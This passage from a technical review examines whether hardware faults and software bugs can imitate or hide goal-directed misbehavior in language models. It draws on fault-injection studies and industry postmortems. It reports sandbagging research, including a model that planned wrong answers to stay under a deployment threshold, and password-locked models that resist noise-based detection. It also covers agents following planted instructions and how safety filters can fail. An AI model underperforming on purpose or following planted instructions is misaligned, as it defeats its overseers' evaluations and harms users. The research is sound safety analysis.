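A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to detect a mistake, but also more text in which a mistake can spread. Sun and colleagues compared the two effects by running GSM8K with and without written reasoning. When they injected activation faults during the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to normal. With weight faults, it fell to about 90 percent of normal. In both cases, the models lost a smaller share of their normal accuracy than when they answered immediately.

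The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of reasoning. In the runs with reasoning, the team never injected activation faults into the final answer, while in the other runs they could inject faults only there. They also injected one fault per answer regardless of length, but on a real chip, a longer answer takes more computation and so has more chances of a fault.

The effect of a fault also depends on where in the reasoning it occurs. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions, the model still got the answer right almost every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10 percent. The team suggests that tokens such as the numbers in a calculation matter more than words like "the." They also found models recovered less often from faults in early tokens than in later ones.

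*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines ordinary rounding differences, which occur even without a hardware fault. In reasoning models, small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change accuracy.

Longer reasoning seems to help a model reach the correct answer despite many brief errors, though it doesn't restore the original text and may take a different route. It helps less when a weight is corrupted, because the model checks its work using the same corrupted weight.

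### Mixture-of-experts models and number formats

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, so a flipped bit in an unused expert has no effect. Huang and colleagues found this protection in a 42-billion-weight version of Phi. When they injected weight faults while the model read the prompt, accuracy on ARC fell by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the smaller standard version. The two versions were about equally sensitive to activation faults.

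Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more fragile than a standard one. While the model reads the prompt, many tokens pass through the faulty expert, and the error can then change which experts later layers use. The mixture-of-experts model was less fragile than the standard one on translation and question answering, where it had to write out its answers. Each team tested only one mixture-of-experts model, and the two models had different designs, so neither result establishes a general rule.

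The evidence on number formats is more consistent. Both teams found bfloat16 the most fragile format and float16 more robust. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768, whereas the same flip in bfloat16 gives 1.7 × 10^38.

Whole-number formats were the most robust, even though they use only four or eight bits per weight. Developers use them to make models smaller, by replacing each weight with the nearest of a limited set of values. A four-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so a flipped bit can't move it outside that range. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, models in these formats kept nearly 100 percent of their normal accuracy after two bits of a weight flipped.

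### Agents that use tools

An agent can check the result of one action before taking the next, so it may be able to recover from a wrong output. Rubey and colleagues tested this in 6,814 runs on 218 tasks, with faults in more than 4,300 of the runs. They used Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8 and Granite 4.1, which each have about 27 to 30 billion weights. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one random weight and left them flipped throughout.

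Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls, which are requests that a tool can't process. Some tried again after detecting that the requested change had not happened. Others compared their request with the tool's required format and corrected it. The two Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with such an error, and Granite did so in 3 percent. No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because the test software ended any run in which the model stopped making valid requests.

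The faults may not have caused all of these errors. Qwen3.8 had by far the highest rate of malformed calls, 61.4 percent, yet it succeeded more often overall with faults (57 percent) than without (51 percent). Its runs without faults probably contain many malformed calls too.

On a set of smart-home tasks, Qwen3.6's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent, while its average output length rose by 51 percent. Across all three task sets, token storms accounted for 96 percent of the extra text. An operator might therefore notice an unusual bill before noticing wrong answers.

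A few faults led agents to make wrong requests that the tools accepted because they were correctly formatted. In the published examples, one agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third sent a warning to the wrong place. Rubey and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### Harmful actions and planted instructions

Most random-fault studies measure whether a model's answers are correct, not how it behaves. In the studies by Huang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, the closest thing to a test of behavior is TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Faults changed the average score by 0.04 percent in Sun's experiments. In Huang's, the lowest average with faults was 60.4 percent, compared with 62.8 percent without them. A wrong choice on this test is a factual mistake, so it isn't evidence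 of deception.

Rubey and colleagues did measure conduct. In one test, they recorded whether an agent followed instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it was reading. To exclude models that had broken down, they compared only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault. Another test put models in fictional situations where they could take harmful actions.

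| Behavior | Model | Without fault | With fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed planted instructions | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Took a harmful action | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Faults barely changed how often agents followed planted instructions. The rise in harmful actions for Qwen3.6 looks more serious, but such actions became slightly less common in the other two models. Judging by the percentages, the samples also seem small, perhaps a few dozen fault-free runs and about 90 faulty ones per model, so chance alone could easily produce the difference. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation.

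None of these studies measured how often a model refuses harmful requests, lies or misreports its own work.

Averages can hide the effect of an individual fault. Rubey and colleagues took one random fault that had led Qwen3.6 to follow a planted instruction and repeated the whole test with the same two bits flipped. The model followed planted instructions in 43 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent without the fault. In tasks that used the messaging program Slack, the figure rose from 57 to 92 percent. The model completed 58 percent of the users' own tasks with the fault and 56 percent without it, so a test of ordinary competence would not have revealed the problem.

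The team chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. The average over all the random faults barely changed, so such faults are probably rare, or other faults that make the model more resistant offset them.

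## Incidents in which computing errors looked like strange model behavior

Rubey and colleagues knew which two bits they had flipped, but engineers who run real systems see the symptom first and have to work back to a cause. Their first guess is often wrong. Several companies have published accounts of such investigations. Of the incidents below, only ByteDance's involve confirmed hardware faults. The others originated progressively further from the chip, but they show how people explain odd output before they know its cause.

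### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

Zheng and colleagues describe a training job in which the loss spiked. Engineers restarted the job from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked again, as it would with an ordinary software bug. The third and fourth runs went smoothly, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Over ten runs, spikes appeared in runs 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the later ones came at different steps from the first two. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time. The engineers stopped the training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that silent corruption had caused the spikes.

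The changing pattern was a strong hint but not proof, because healthy machines can also give different results from one run to the next, for example when the network changes the order in which they add up gradients. The number of reruns also mattered. Spikes occurred in six of the eight runs that Zheng and colleagues describe. If every run had a three-in-four chance of a spike, a team that stopped after two reruns would have seen spikes in both more than half the time, and would then have had little reason to doubt its software diagnosis.

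The two crashes described earlier were misleading in a different way. Their error messages pointed to correct code a few lines after the faulty calculation. Programmers usually start looking for a bug where the program stopped, so they looked in the wrong place first.

ByteDance's engineers tended to suspect software first because hardware faults are rare. They often spent days or weeks examining the training system piece by piece, and accepted a hardware explanation only after ruling out everything else. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when engineers rely on repeated software runs, finding a defect that visibly disturbs the loss in 1 percent of attempts takes about 2.9 percent of the computing needed for the whole training run. If the defect disturbs the loss in only 0.01 percent of attempts, they estimate that finding it takes nearly three times as much computing as the training run.

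The people involved were looking at loss curves and crash reports, and the possible explanations were a bug, unstable arithmetic or a faulty chip. They had no reason to suspect that the model had a goal.

### Mismatched arithmetic in reinforcement learning

The causes of other training failures are less certain. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to compute the updates. Both programs should assign each token the same probability when given the same weights and text, but they may round numbers differently.

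*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few badly mismatched tokens, sometimes only one, often caused a whole sequence to collapse. For most tokens in such a sequence, the probabilities from the generating program and the training program differed by around 0.001. For the bad tokens, the generating program could give a probability above 0.4 while the training program gave one as low as 0.01. The model was therefore learning from tokens that, according to the training program, it should almost never have written. Strictly filtering these samples out of training prevented the damage, while other remedies only delayed it by a few steps.

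The developers blame "hardware or numerical precision mismatches," which doesn't establish that any chip was defective, because two working chips of different types can round the same calculation differently. Until someone identifies the source more exactly, this case should be classified between hardware and software problems.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing ordinary training with a version that has none. The mismatch alone was a significant factor in triggering collapse. The paper also lists other possible causes, including badly chosen settings and reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. A researcher could therefore attribute a collapse to reward hacking when it began with rounding.

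### Anthropic's TPU errors in 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed model comes from Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers to three overlapping bugs, none of which was a hardware fault. Two involved software that controls how TPUs calculate, and the third sent requests to the wrong servers.

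| Cause | Effect | Models and dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error that sent requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Weaker answers | Sonnet 4, from August 5; fix began September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | not published |
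| Compiler error in token selection | Likely tokens wrongly dropped | Haiku 3.5, late August to September 4; Opus 3, until September 12; possibly Sonnet 4 | not published |

The percentages apply only to the routing error and only to requests for Sonnet 4. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected much more than average. Without similar figures for the other two bugs, nobody outside the company can say how many answers the TPU errors changed.

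The misconfiguration produced the strangest text. A change meant to make the servers faster sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Anthropic gives the example of a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer to an English question. Huang and colleagues saw a similar symptom when flipping one bit in DeepSeek's model made it switch to Chinese. Foreign characters in an English answer are therefore not enough to tell whether the hardware or the software is at fault.

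The compiler error could affect how Claude picked its next token. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. To pick a token, the software ranks the possible tokens by probability and keeps only the most likely ones, usually enough to make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the total. The model computed these probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler could convert some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most likely.

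Suppose one step records the highest probability as 0.4301, while another rounds the same number to 0.4297. If the software then looks for a token with a probability of at least 0.4301, it finds none and drops the best candidate. Anthropic noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

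It had masked a second bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. The method returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The failure could also depend on which operations ran before or after the method, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

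ByteDance's defective GPUs were erratic in much the same way. In Anthropic's case, the chip worked properly but was running incorrect instructions. Engineers could easily have blamed faulty hardware, because the error was intermittent and faded when they examined it closely.

### Why it took weeks, and what users suspected

The first complaints arrived in early August and looked like the usual variation in user feedback. Each bug had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed contradictory. A routine change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but Anthropic did not immediately connect it with the rise in complaints.

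The company's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Similarly, many of the simulated faults changed some words without changing whether the final answer was correct. Privacy rules also limited access to conversations that users had not reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers that had gone wrong.

Better tests of the model may not be enough, because a model can recover from a wrong token ranking and still answer correctly. A direct check of the arithmetic can catch the error even then. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that the published test for the compiler bug printed its results but didn't check them automatically.

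Meanwhile, users speculated that Anthropic was throttling the models or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the company had recently admitted to another bug, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality on purpose and credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the bugs.

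These users saw a purpose behind a computing error, but they attributed it to the company. The published accounts give no sign that many of them thought Claude was deliberately underperforming.

### OpenAI's night of gibberish

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began to write nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to an update meant to improve the service. The update introduced an error into the step that selects tokens, so the model "chose slightly wrong numbers." Each number stands for a token, so a slightly wrong number can produce an unrelated word.

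The incident happened because inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU, gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. This was also a software bug, although it depended on the hardware. OpenAI did not say that any GPU was defective, and it ended the incident by correcting the software.

OpenAI announced seven minutes after its first public notice that it had identified the problem, and declared ChatGPT normal again about seven and a half hours after that notice. Anthropic took eight days to remove the misconfiguration that produced foreign characters, and about a month to begin fixing the routing error. The companies and bugs were different, but the order makes sense because gibberish is much easier to recognize than a slightly worse answer.

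### Claude Code's missing reasoning

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product. The weights had not changed, and the system that runs the model for other customers was working normally.

One change reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and another instructed it to write less. The third is more relevant here because it contained a bug that changed the information the model had about its own actions.

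Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it edited a file or used a tool. On March 26, Anthropic made a change to save time. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If a user sent a message during a task, the model lost even its reasoning for that task.

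The model kept working but gradually lost the record of its reasons for earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. If someone had asked why it made an earlier edit, it would have had to infer a reason from the code and the remaining conversation. That reason could easily have been wrong, and a user might have thought the model was hiding its real one.

Some of the complaints resembled behavior that safety researchers look for. LeadDev, a trade publication for software engineers, reports that users said the model was ignoring instructions and sometimes taking inappropriate shortcuts. The complaints covered a period with several changes, so nobody can attribute each one to the missing reasoning. Some may have been about ordinary mistakes.

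The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

### The reversed reward in GPT-2

The clearest case of misbehavior that looked purposeful is also the least related to hardware. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in ways that people preferred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the method, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the effects of a sign error in the code.

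The training balanced two things. A reward *r* predicted how highly people would rate a continuation, and a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. If ρ(*y*) is the original model's probability of writing the text *y*, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model writes *y* with a probability proportional to

ρ(*y*) × e^(*r*/β).

While reorganizing the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI says that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The short description leaves some room for interpretation. Since the text stayed fluent, the most likely reading is that the two reversals together left the penalty working normally and turned only the human ratings upside down. The formula then becomes

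ρ(*y*) × e^(−*r*/β).

Suppose the original model was equally likely to write a pleasant continuation with a reward of 1 and an unpleasant one with a reward of −1, and that β is 0.5. Correct training makes the pleasant continuation about 55 times as likely as the unpleasant one, and the bug reverses that ratio. Gibberish stays rare either way because ρ is close to zero for it.

Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon produced nothing else. OpenAI called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output." The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found out only after it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a training run, like the cord that lets a worker halt a Toyota assembly line.

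Someone who saw only the output might have concluded that the model was determined to defy its instructions. In one sense that would have been right, since training had accidentally given the model a disposition to write such text. The sign error reversed the ratings consistently, so the updates kept pushing in the same direction. A random flip of one sign bit in a chip would reverse a single number, and the rest of the training would continue as before.

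### No known case of a fault mistaken for a motive

There appears to be no published case in which investigators mistook a hardware fault for deception, sabotage or another goal-directed anomaly and later found the defective chip, or in which they first blamed the hardware and later found that the model's own disposition was responsible. Rubey and colleagues measured a rise in harmful actions in one model, but it came from faults they had simulated, and the other two models showed no consistent rise.

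When a model has clearly misbehaved, investigators have looked for the cause in its training. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic looked for the source of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning in one of the incidents but could not identify a single root cause in the training.

The published cases are a selected sample, so the absence of such a case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Companies decide which incidents to explain, and they have the strongest reason to do so after many customers have complained. Anthropic says in a passage of the 2025 postmortem quoted by Willison that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its systems. An investigation that never finds a cause is also less likely to be published.

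Known incidents probably overrepresent software bugs. A faulty update can reach thousands of servers within hours, and users soon start comparing their experiences. A defective chip affects only the requests it handles. If it changed a few answers a week, the people who received them would have little reason to connect their complaints, and the company might never look for the chip.

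## Whether a fault can imitate or hide goal-directed behavior

A hardware fault could make a model look as if it had a hidden aim when it has none, or it could keep investigators from noticing an aim the model does have. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility on a real defective chip, so the arguments below are mostly inferences from studies of defects, simulated faults and deliberately altered models.

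### Why random errors rarely look like a goal

Goal-directed behavior usually takes several coordinated steps. To hide a poor test result, a model has to detect that the result matters, produce a false one, and give the same false account when the question is reworded. Training can produce such a pattern because it keeps adjusting the weights toward whatever earns a higher score. No comparable process selects hardware errors. Whether a faulty multiplier fails depends on its voltage, temperature, age and inputs, regardless of what the error would achieve.

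Random noise in a model's weights is a poor imitation of slight sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) added random noise to all the weights of a small model and gave it multiple-choice reasoning questions. As they increased the noise, accuracy stayed between 88 and 90 percent and then collapsed, with no usable level in between.

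A faulty model looks even less like one that is holding back a lot. When Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20 percent of its ability, it got 1.2 percent of the questions right, whereas guessing among the four options would have scored about 25 percent. A model can score that far below chance only by recognizing the right answers and avoiding them, which random errors don't do. A broken model can also score close to zero, as two of the models fine-tuned on defective machines did, but usually because it has stopped giving usable answers.

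A hardware fault differs from noise spread over every weight because it changes fewer numbers and may change them enormously. The argument from coordination is also weaker for a very capable model, which can already plan, write dialogue for a liar and play a saboteur. A fault would only have to change when the model uses those abilities. How likely that is depends on how many places in the model work like a switch.

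### The odds of one random flip

A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.12 trillion bits. Suppose that 1,000 of those bits could each cause a coherent change in the model's conduct if flipped. The 1,000 is purely an assumption, because nobody has counted such bits. One random flip would then hit one of them with a probability of

1,000 / 1,120,000,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10^(−10),

or about 9 in 10 billion. A million separate random flips would raise the chance to only about 1 in 1,100. Putting many flips into the same copy of the model doesn't help much, because the model breaks first. At one flip per billion bits, the rate above which every bad answer in one set of programming tests was garbled, this model would have 1,120 flipped bits and still only a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a switch.

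This estimate depends on the assumption that there are 1,000 such bits. If there were a million, the chance for one flip would be about 9 in 10 million. Even that may be far too low for small changes in behavior. Rubey and colleagues ran their agents with random faults more than 4,300 times, and at least one of those faults made a model clearly more willing to follow planted instructions. One in 4,300 is about 260,000 times the estimate of 9 in 10 billion for 1,000 bits.

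That comparison is rough, since it rests on a single case in a smaller model, and each fault flipped two bits. Even so, a random fault may sometimes strengthen or weaken a tendency the model already has, but creating a new aim would take much more. In the agent experiment, the aim came from the attacker who planted the instructions.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that flipping a few deliberately chosen bits could weaken a model's safety behavior, while random flips caused only isolated fluctuations. The targeted flips served a goal because people chose the bits for that purpose, and nobody makes that choice in an accidental fault.

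### Defects that resemble a hidden trigger

The odds calculated above for a single random flip are of little use for judging persistent defects, because the calculation treats each flip as a new random draw from all the bits in the model. A persistent defect sits in one circuit, and every calculation that uses the circuit is exposed to it. Simulations by Tung and colleagues showed that the wrong values also tend to form patterns.

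A defective chip often makes errors only on certain input values, so the defect could look like a hidden trigger in the model. Researchers have built models with real triggers to study them, such as password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a particular string. To someone who didn't know the password, such a model would seem sometimes capable and sometimes strangely weak, and a model running on a defective chip might look the same.

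A hardware defect resembles a trained trigger only in part, because a trained trigger can respond to meaning. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and varied the wording during training. The model got 85 percent of questions right without such a cue and 4 percent right with a cue in wording it had never seen. A defect responds to the numbers reaching one circuit. Those numbers change with the rest of the prompt and the position of each word, so the errors a defect causes should be scattered across subjects.

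This inference could fail in particular cases. Some languages or subjects may produce larger activations in certain layers, so a chip that fails only on large values would make more errors on them. A fault can also repeat one simple mistake, as when an irradiated chip labeled 39 images in a row "bird." An elaborate deception repeated in different situations would be much harder to attribute to a fault.

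A fault can pass for goal-directed behavior even when the resemblance is weak, if the observer is looking for a motive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. One team prepared five models, some trained to underperform, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. The first team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages.

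In the first round, the investigators missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three innocent models, partly because the oddities looked suspicious. Knowing they were looking for sandbaggers may have made them quicker to accuse. But a single flipped bit has also made a model switch languages, so a hardware fault could raise the same kind of false suspicion.

### When one wrong word changes an agent's plan

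A fault that lasts a fraction of a second can affect an agent's behavior for hours if it changes information the agent then relies on. Suppose an agent is clearing disk space and has recorded in its notes that a backup is "not verified." If a fault causes it to read the note without the "not," it may delete the original files, finish the cleanup and report success. Every later step would make sense given the mistake, but someone who saw only the missing files and the report might suspect sabotage.

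A related experiment without a hardware fault suggests that a few words can greatly change a model's behavior. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems and let it find a developer's note. One version of the note warned that the model would not be deployed if it did too well, and the other that it would not be deployed if it did poorly. With the first version, Mistral Large solved two-thirds of 30 problems, and in some of its written reasoning it planned to give a wrong answer to stay under the limit.

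A fault that made the model misread the second note as the first could, in principle, cause the same underperformance. This would be only partly an imitation of goal-directed behavior, because the model's tendency to underperform in response to the first note would still come from training. Finding the faulty chip would explain the underperformance on that occasion, but the model would still underperform when its input appeared to give it a reason to.

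When the fault only changes a fact, as in the backup example, the coherence of the agent's behavior comes entirely from its own competence. The odd behavior should disappear when the agent restarts the task, unless it has saved the mistake in a file. The agent that misread a number in Rubey and colleagues' tests fits this description.

### Faults during training

An error during training can change a model's dispositions permanently. Ma and colleagues trained models on real defective machines and found that question answering changed about as much as it does with a different random seed. If the same holds for conduct, which nobody has tested, corruption could alter any trait that already varies between seeds. For example, a model might misreport 2 percent of its failures instead of 1 percent.

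The objective and the training data reward the same behavior whether or not a faulty chip disturbs training, and nothing about a random disturbance would favor deception over honesty. If a model trained on a defective machine turned out to be systematically deceptive, it is more likely that the training rewarded deception than that the fault caused it, and models trained from other random seeds would probably have a similar problem.

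An error that always pushes the same way can give training a direction that nobody intended, as the reversed sign in GPT-2's training code did. A defective chip could do this on a smaller scale if it computed the rewards in reinforcement learning and regularly scored one kind of answer too high. Training would then select for that kind of answer.

In a large training run, though, one faulty chip would score only a small share of the answers, and correct answers scored on the other chips would still be rewarded. There appears to be no published case of a model learning a new goal because of a hardware fault.

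### What random noise does to deliberate underperformance

A fault should be able to hide a disposition more easily than imitate one, because breaking a behavior takes less precision than building one. The closest evidence comes from experiments that added random noise to the weights of models that were deliberately underperforming.

Tice and colleagues made models sandbag in three ways. They told some to answer wrongly, used others that were password-locked, and showed Mistral Large the developer's note. They then added small random numbers, centered on zero, to weights throughout each model. They increased the typical size of these numbers from 0 to 0.01 in about 100 steps, and repeated the whole series with five sets of random numbers. Their measure was the improvement ratio

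φ = *m* / *b*,

where *b* is the accuracy without noise and *m* is the best accuracy at any noise level.

Noise mostly reduced accuracy in models that had not been made to underperform, and their highest ratio was 1.14. In models told to underperform, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3, and the increase was statistically significant in all 17 combinations of model and test. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. Two noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 mathematics problems, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive in the note.

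The ratio exaggerates some of these effects, since a tenfold improvement could mean a rise from 2 to 20 percent or from 9 to 90 percent. The method also picks the best of about 500 noisy versions, so some improvement will appear by luck, but luck doesn't explain the Mistral Large result. If the model had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, its chance of solving all 30 would be (2/3)^30, or about 1 in 190,000. The chance of at least one perfect score in 500 attempts would still be under 0.3 percent.

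The noise seems to have disrupted the underperformance more than the underlying skill. That helps in measuring what a model can do, but it would conceal the evidence from anyone testing whether the model sandbags, because the model would look capable and cooperative.

### Later tests of the noise method

Later results depend heavily on how the researchers made the model underperform. A student project, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, reproduced the main effect with a different model and dataset, although a little noise sometimes lowered the score before more noise raised it. But Fabien Roger, one of Tice's co-authors, found in *Fuzzing LLMs Sometimes Makes Them Reveal Their Secrets* (2025) that noise was "surprisingly ineffective" at recovering ability on mathematics problems.

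Taylor and colleagues tried the method after their exercise, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model had been trained to underperform and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing normally. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger, and they called the method unreliable. They had typically seen scores double in models that had only been told to underperform.

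Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, found a similar split. They chose the noise level using a separate set of questions and reported the average of five trials, which avoids much of the luck in picking the best result. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, for models told to underperform.

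| Model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% |

Noise helped three of the four models, though Llama's results varied widely between trials. It did little for models that had learned in training to underperform. Two password-locked models scored about 16 percent with noise, and two others with an added defense against such methods scored almost zero. Other techniques raised these four models' scores to between 39 and 61 percent, so they still had the ability.

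Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models and found that noise recovered at most 3 percent of the hidden performance. In one small model, they could describe the lock by a position along one direction in the activations, with the locked state at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed low until they moved the activations to about +31, then rose steeply. This may explain why noise recovered so little of the performance.

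To open this lock, a disturbance has to move the activations about 59 units in the right direction. Most random disturbances point almost entirely in other directions. If each token's activations consist of about 1,500 numbers, a typical random disturbance would have to be about 39 times (roughly the square root of 1,500) as large as one aimed in the right direction. A disturbance that large would probably also ruin the model's other abilities. This is an estimate from geometry, but it fits Le and colleagues' finding that changes in random directions recovered almost nothing.

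### A fault that suppresses behavior during a test

None of these noise experiments simulated a hardware fault. They show that random changes can remove a behavior that depends on instructions in the prompt, but usually fail to remove one trained into the weights. A lasting disposition is trained into the weights, so an accidental fault is less likely to suppress it. In Rubey and colleagues' tests with simulated weight faults, agents followed planted instructions about as often as before, which also gives no sign that faults generally suppress such tendencies.

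The fault would also have to affect the model during the test and be absent afterward. If a company spread a test evenly over 100 accelerators and one was defective, about 99 percent of the answers would be unaffected. But if a small test ran on a single server with a damaged copy of the weights, every answer would come from a slightly different model than the one the company released. Checking accuracy might not reveal the problem, since the fault that made one agent follow planted instructions more often left its success at ordinary tasks almost unchanged.

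A fault could also affect behavior indirectly, if a model noticed that something was wrong and behaved differently because of it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight open models for one sentence in a prompt and asked the models whether anyone had done so. With no disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest noise that still let them answer simple questions, most answered yes at least 95.9 percent of the time.

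A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested could treat such noise as a clue, which is a reason for caution with the noise method. This concern probably matters less for hardware faults. The researchers disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, and the models still did no better than chance at detecting the noise when it was weak. A single wrong number would usually be much harder to notice, unless it was very large.

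### A fault that damages records or filters

Investigators depend on transcripts, logs and test scores, and the computers that process these can also make errors. Records can vanish without an error message, as they did in Meta's Spark application. If the missing records had been conversations from a safety test, the report would have left them out.

An accidental fault would delete records regardless of whether they showed misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaved in 5 of 10,000 test conversations and a fault deleted 1 percent of the records at random. The chance of losing all five would be about 1 in 10 billion. If the model had misbehaved in only one conversation, the chance of losing that record would be 1 in 100. Damaged records are therefore most likely to hide misbehavior when it is rare and there is only one copy of the evidence.

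A fault can also make a filter fail. Many services use a second model to score each answer and block it if the score passes a limit. If the limit was 0.9 and a defective chip turned a score of 0.97 into 0.24, the filter would let the answer through. Meta writes more broadly that corrupted results from a working model "can bypass policies related to privacy or integrity."

The only reason Meta gives is that the errors are "not constrained by boundaries." It describes no case, experiment or rate. The statement is plausible, since a filter is a calculation and a wrong input can produce a wrong decision, but it isn't evidence that this has happened or that corruption tends to favor harmful answers. An error could just as easily block a harmless one. A harmful answer that passed a broken filter also wouldn't be evidence that the model had tried to evade it.

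### Real behavior dismissed as a glitch

A fault could also hide a disposition without affecting the model, by giving engineers a plausible but wrong explanation for the model's behavior. If a model takes a strange action once and engineers can't reproduce it, someone may suggest a bad chip. That explanation is attractive because it requires no change to the model, and it becomes hard to disprove once the suspect machine has gone for repair.

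Failing to reproduce a behavior is weak evidence that a glitch caused it. If a model does something in 1 of every 200 attempts at a task, a team that repeats the task 100 times has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing it. If the behavior depends on a trigger the team doesn't know about, as in a password-locked model, they may never see it however often they try, and the model would look to them very much like an unreliable machine.

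So far, engineers seem to make the opposite mistake more often, suspecting software when the hardware is at fault, as ByteDance's engineers did at first. But they were looking at crashes and training curves, which had no bearing on claims about a model's safety. A company about to release a model would have stronger reasons to hope that a faulty chip explained the model's anomalous behavior.

Finding a defective chip wouldn't prove that it caused the model's behavior either. If one accelerator in a thousand is faulty, as Meta reports for its devices, a group of 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one faulty accelerator. Investigators who search long enough will therefore often find a defect, even if it didn't affect the model's behavior.

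## How investigators separate a hardware fault from the model's own behavior

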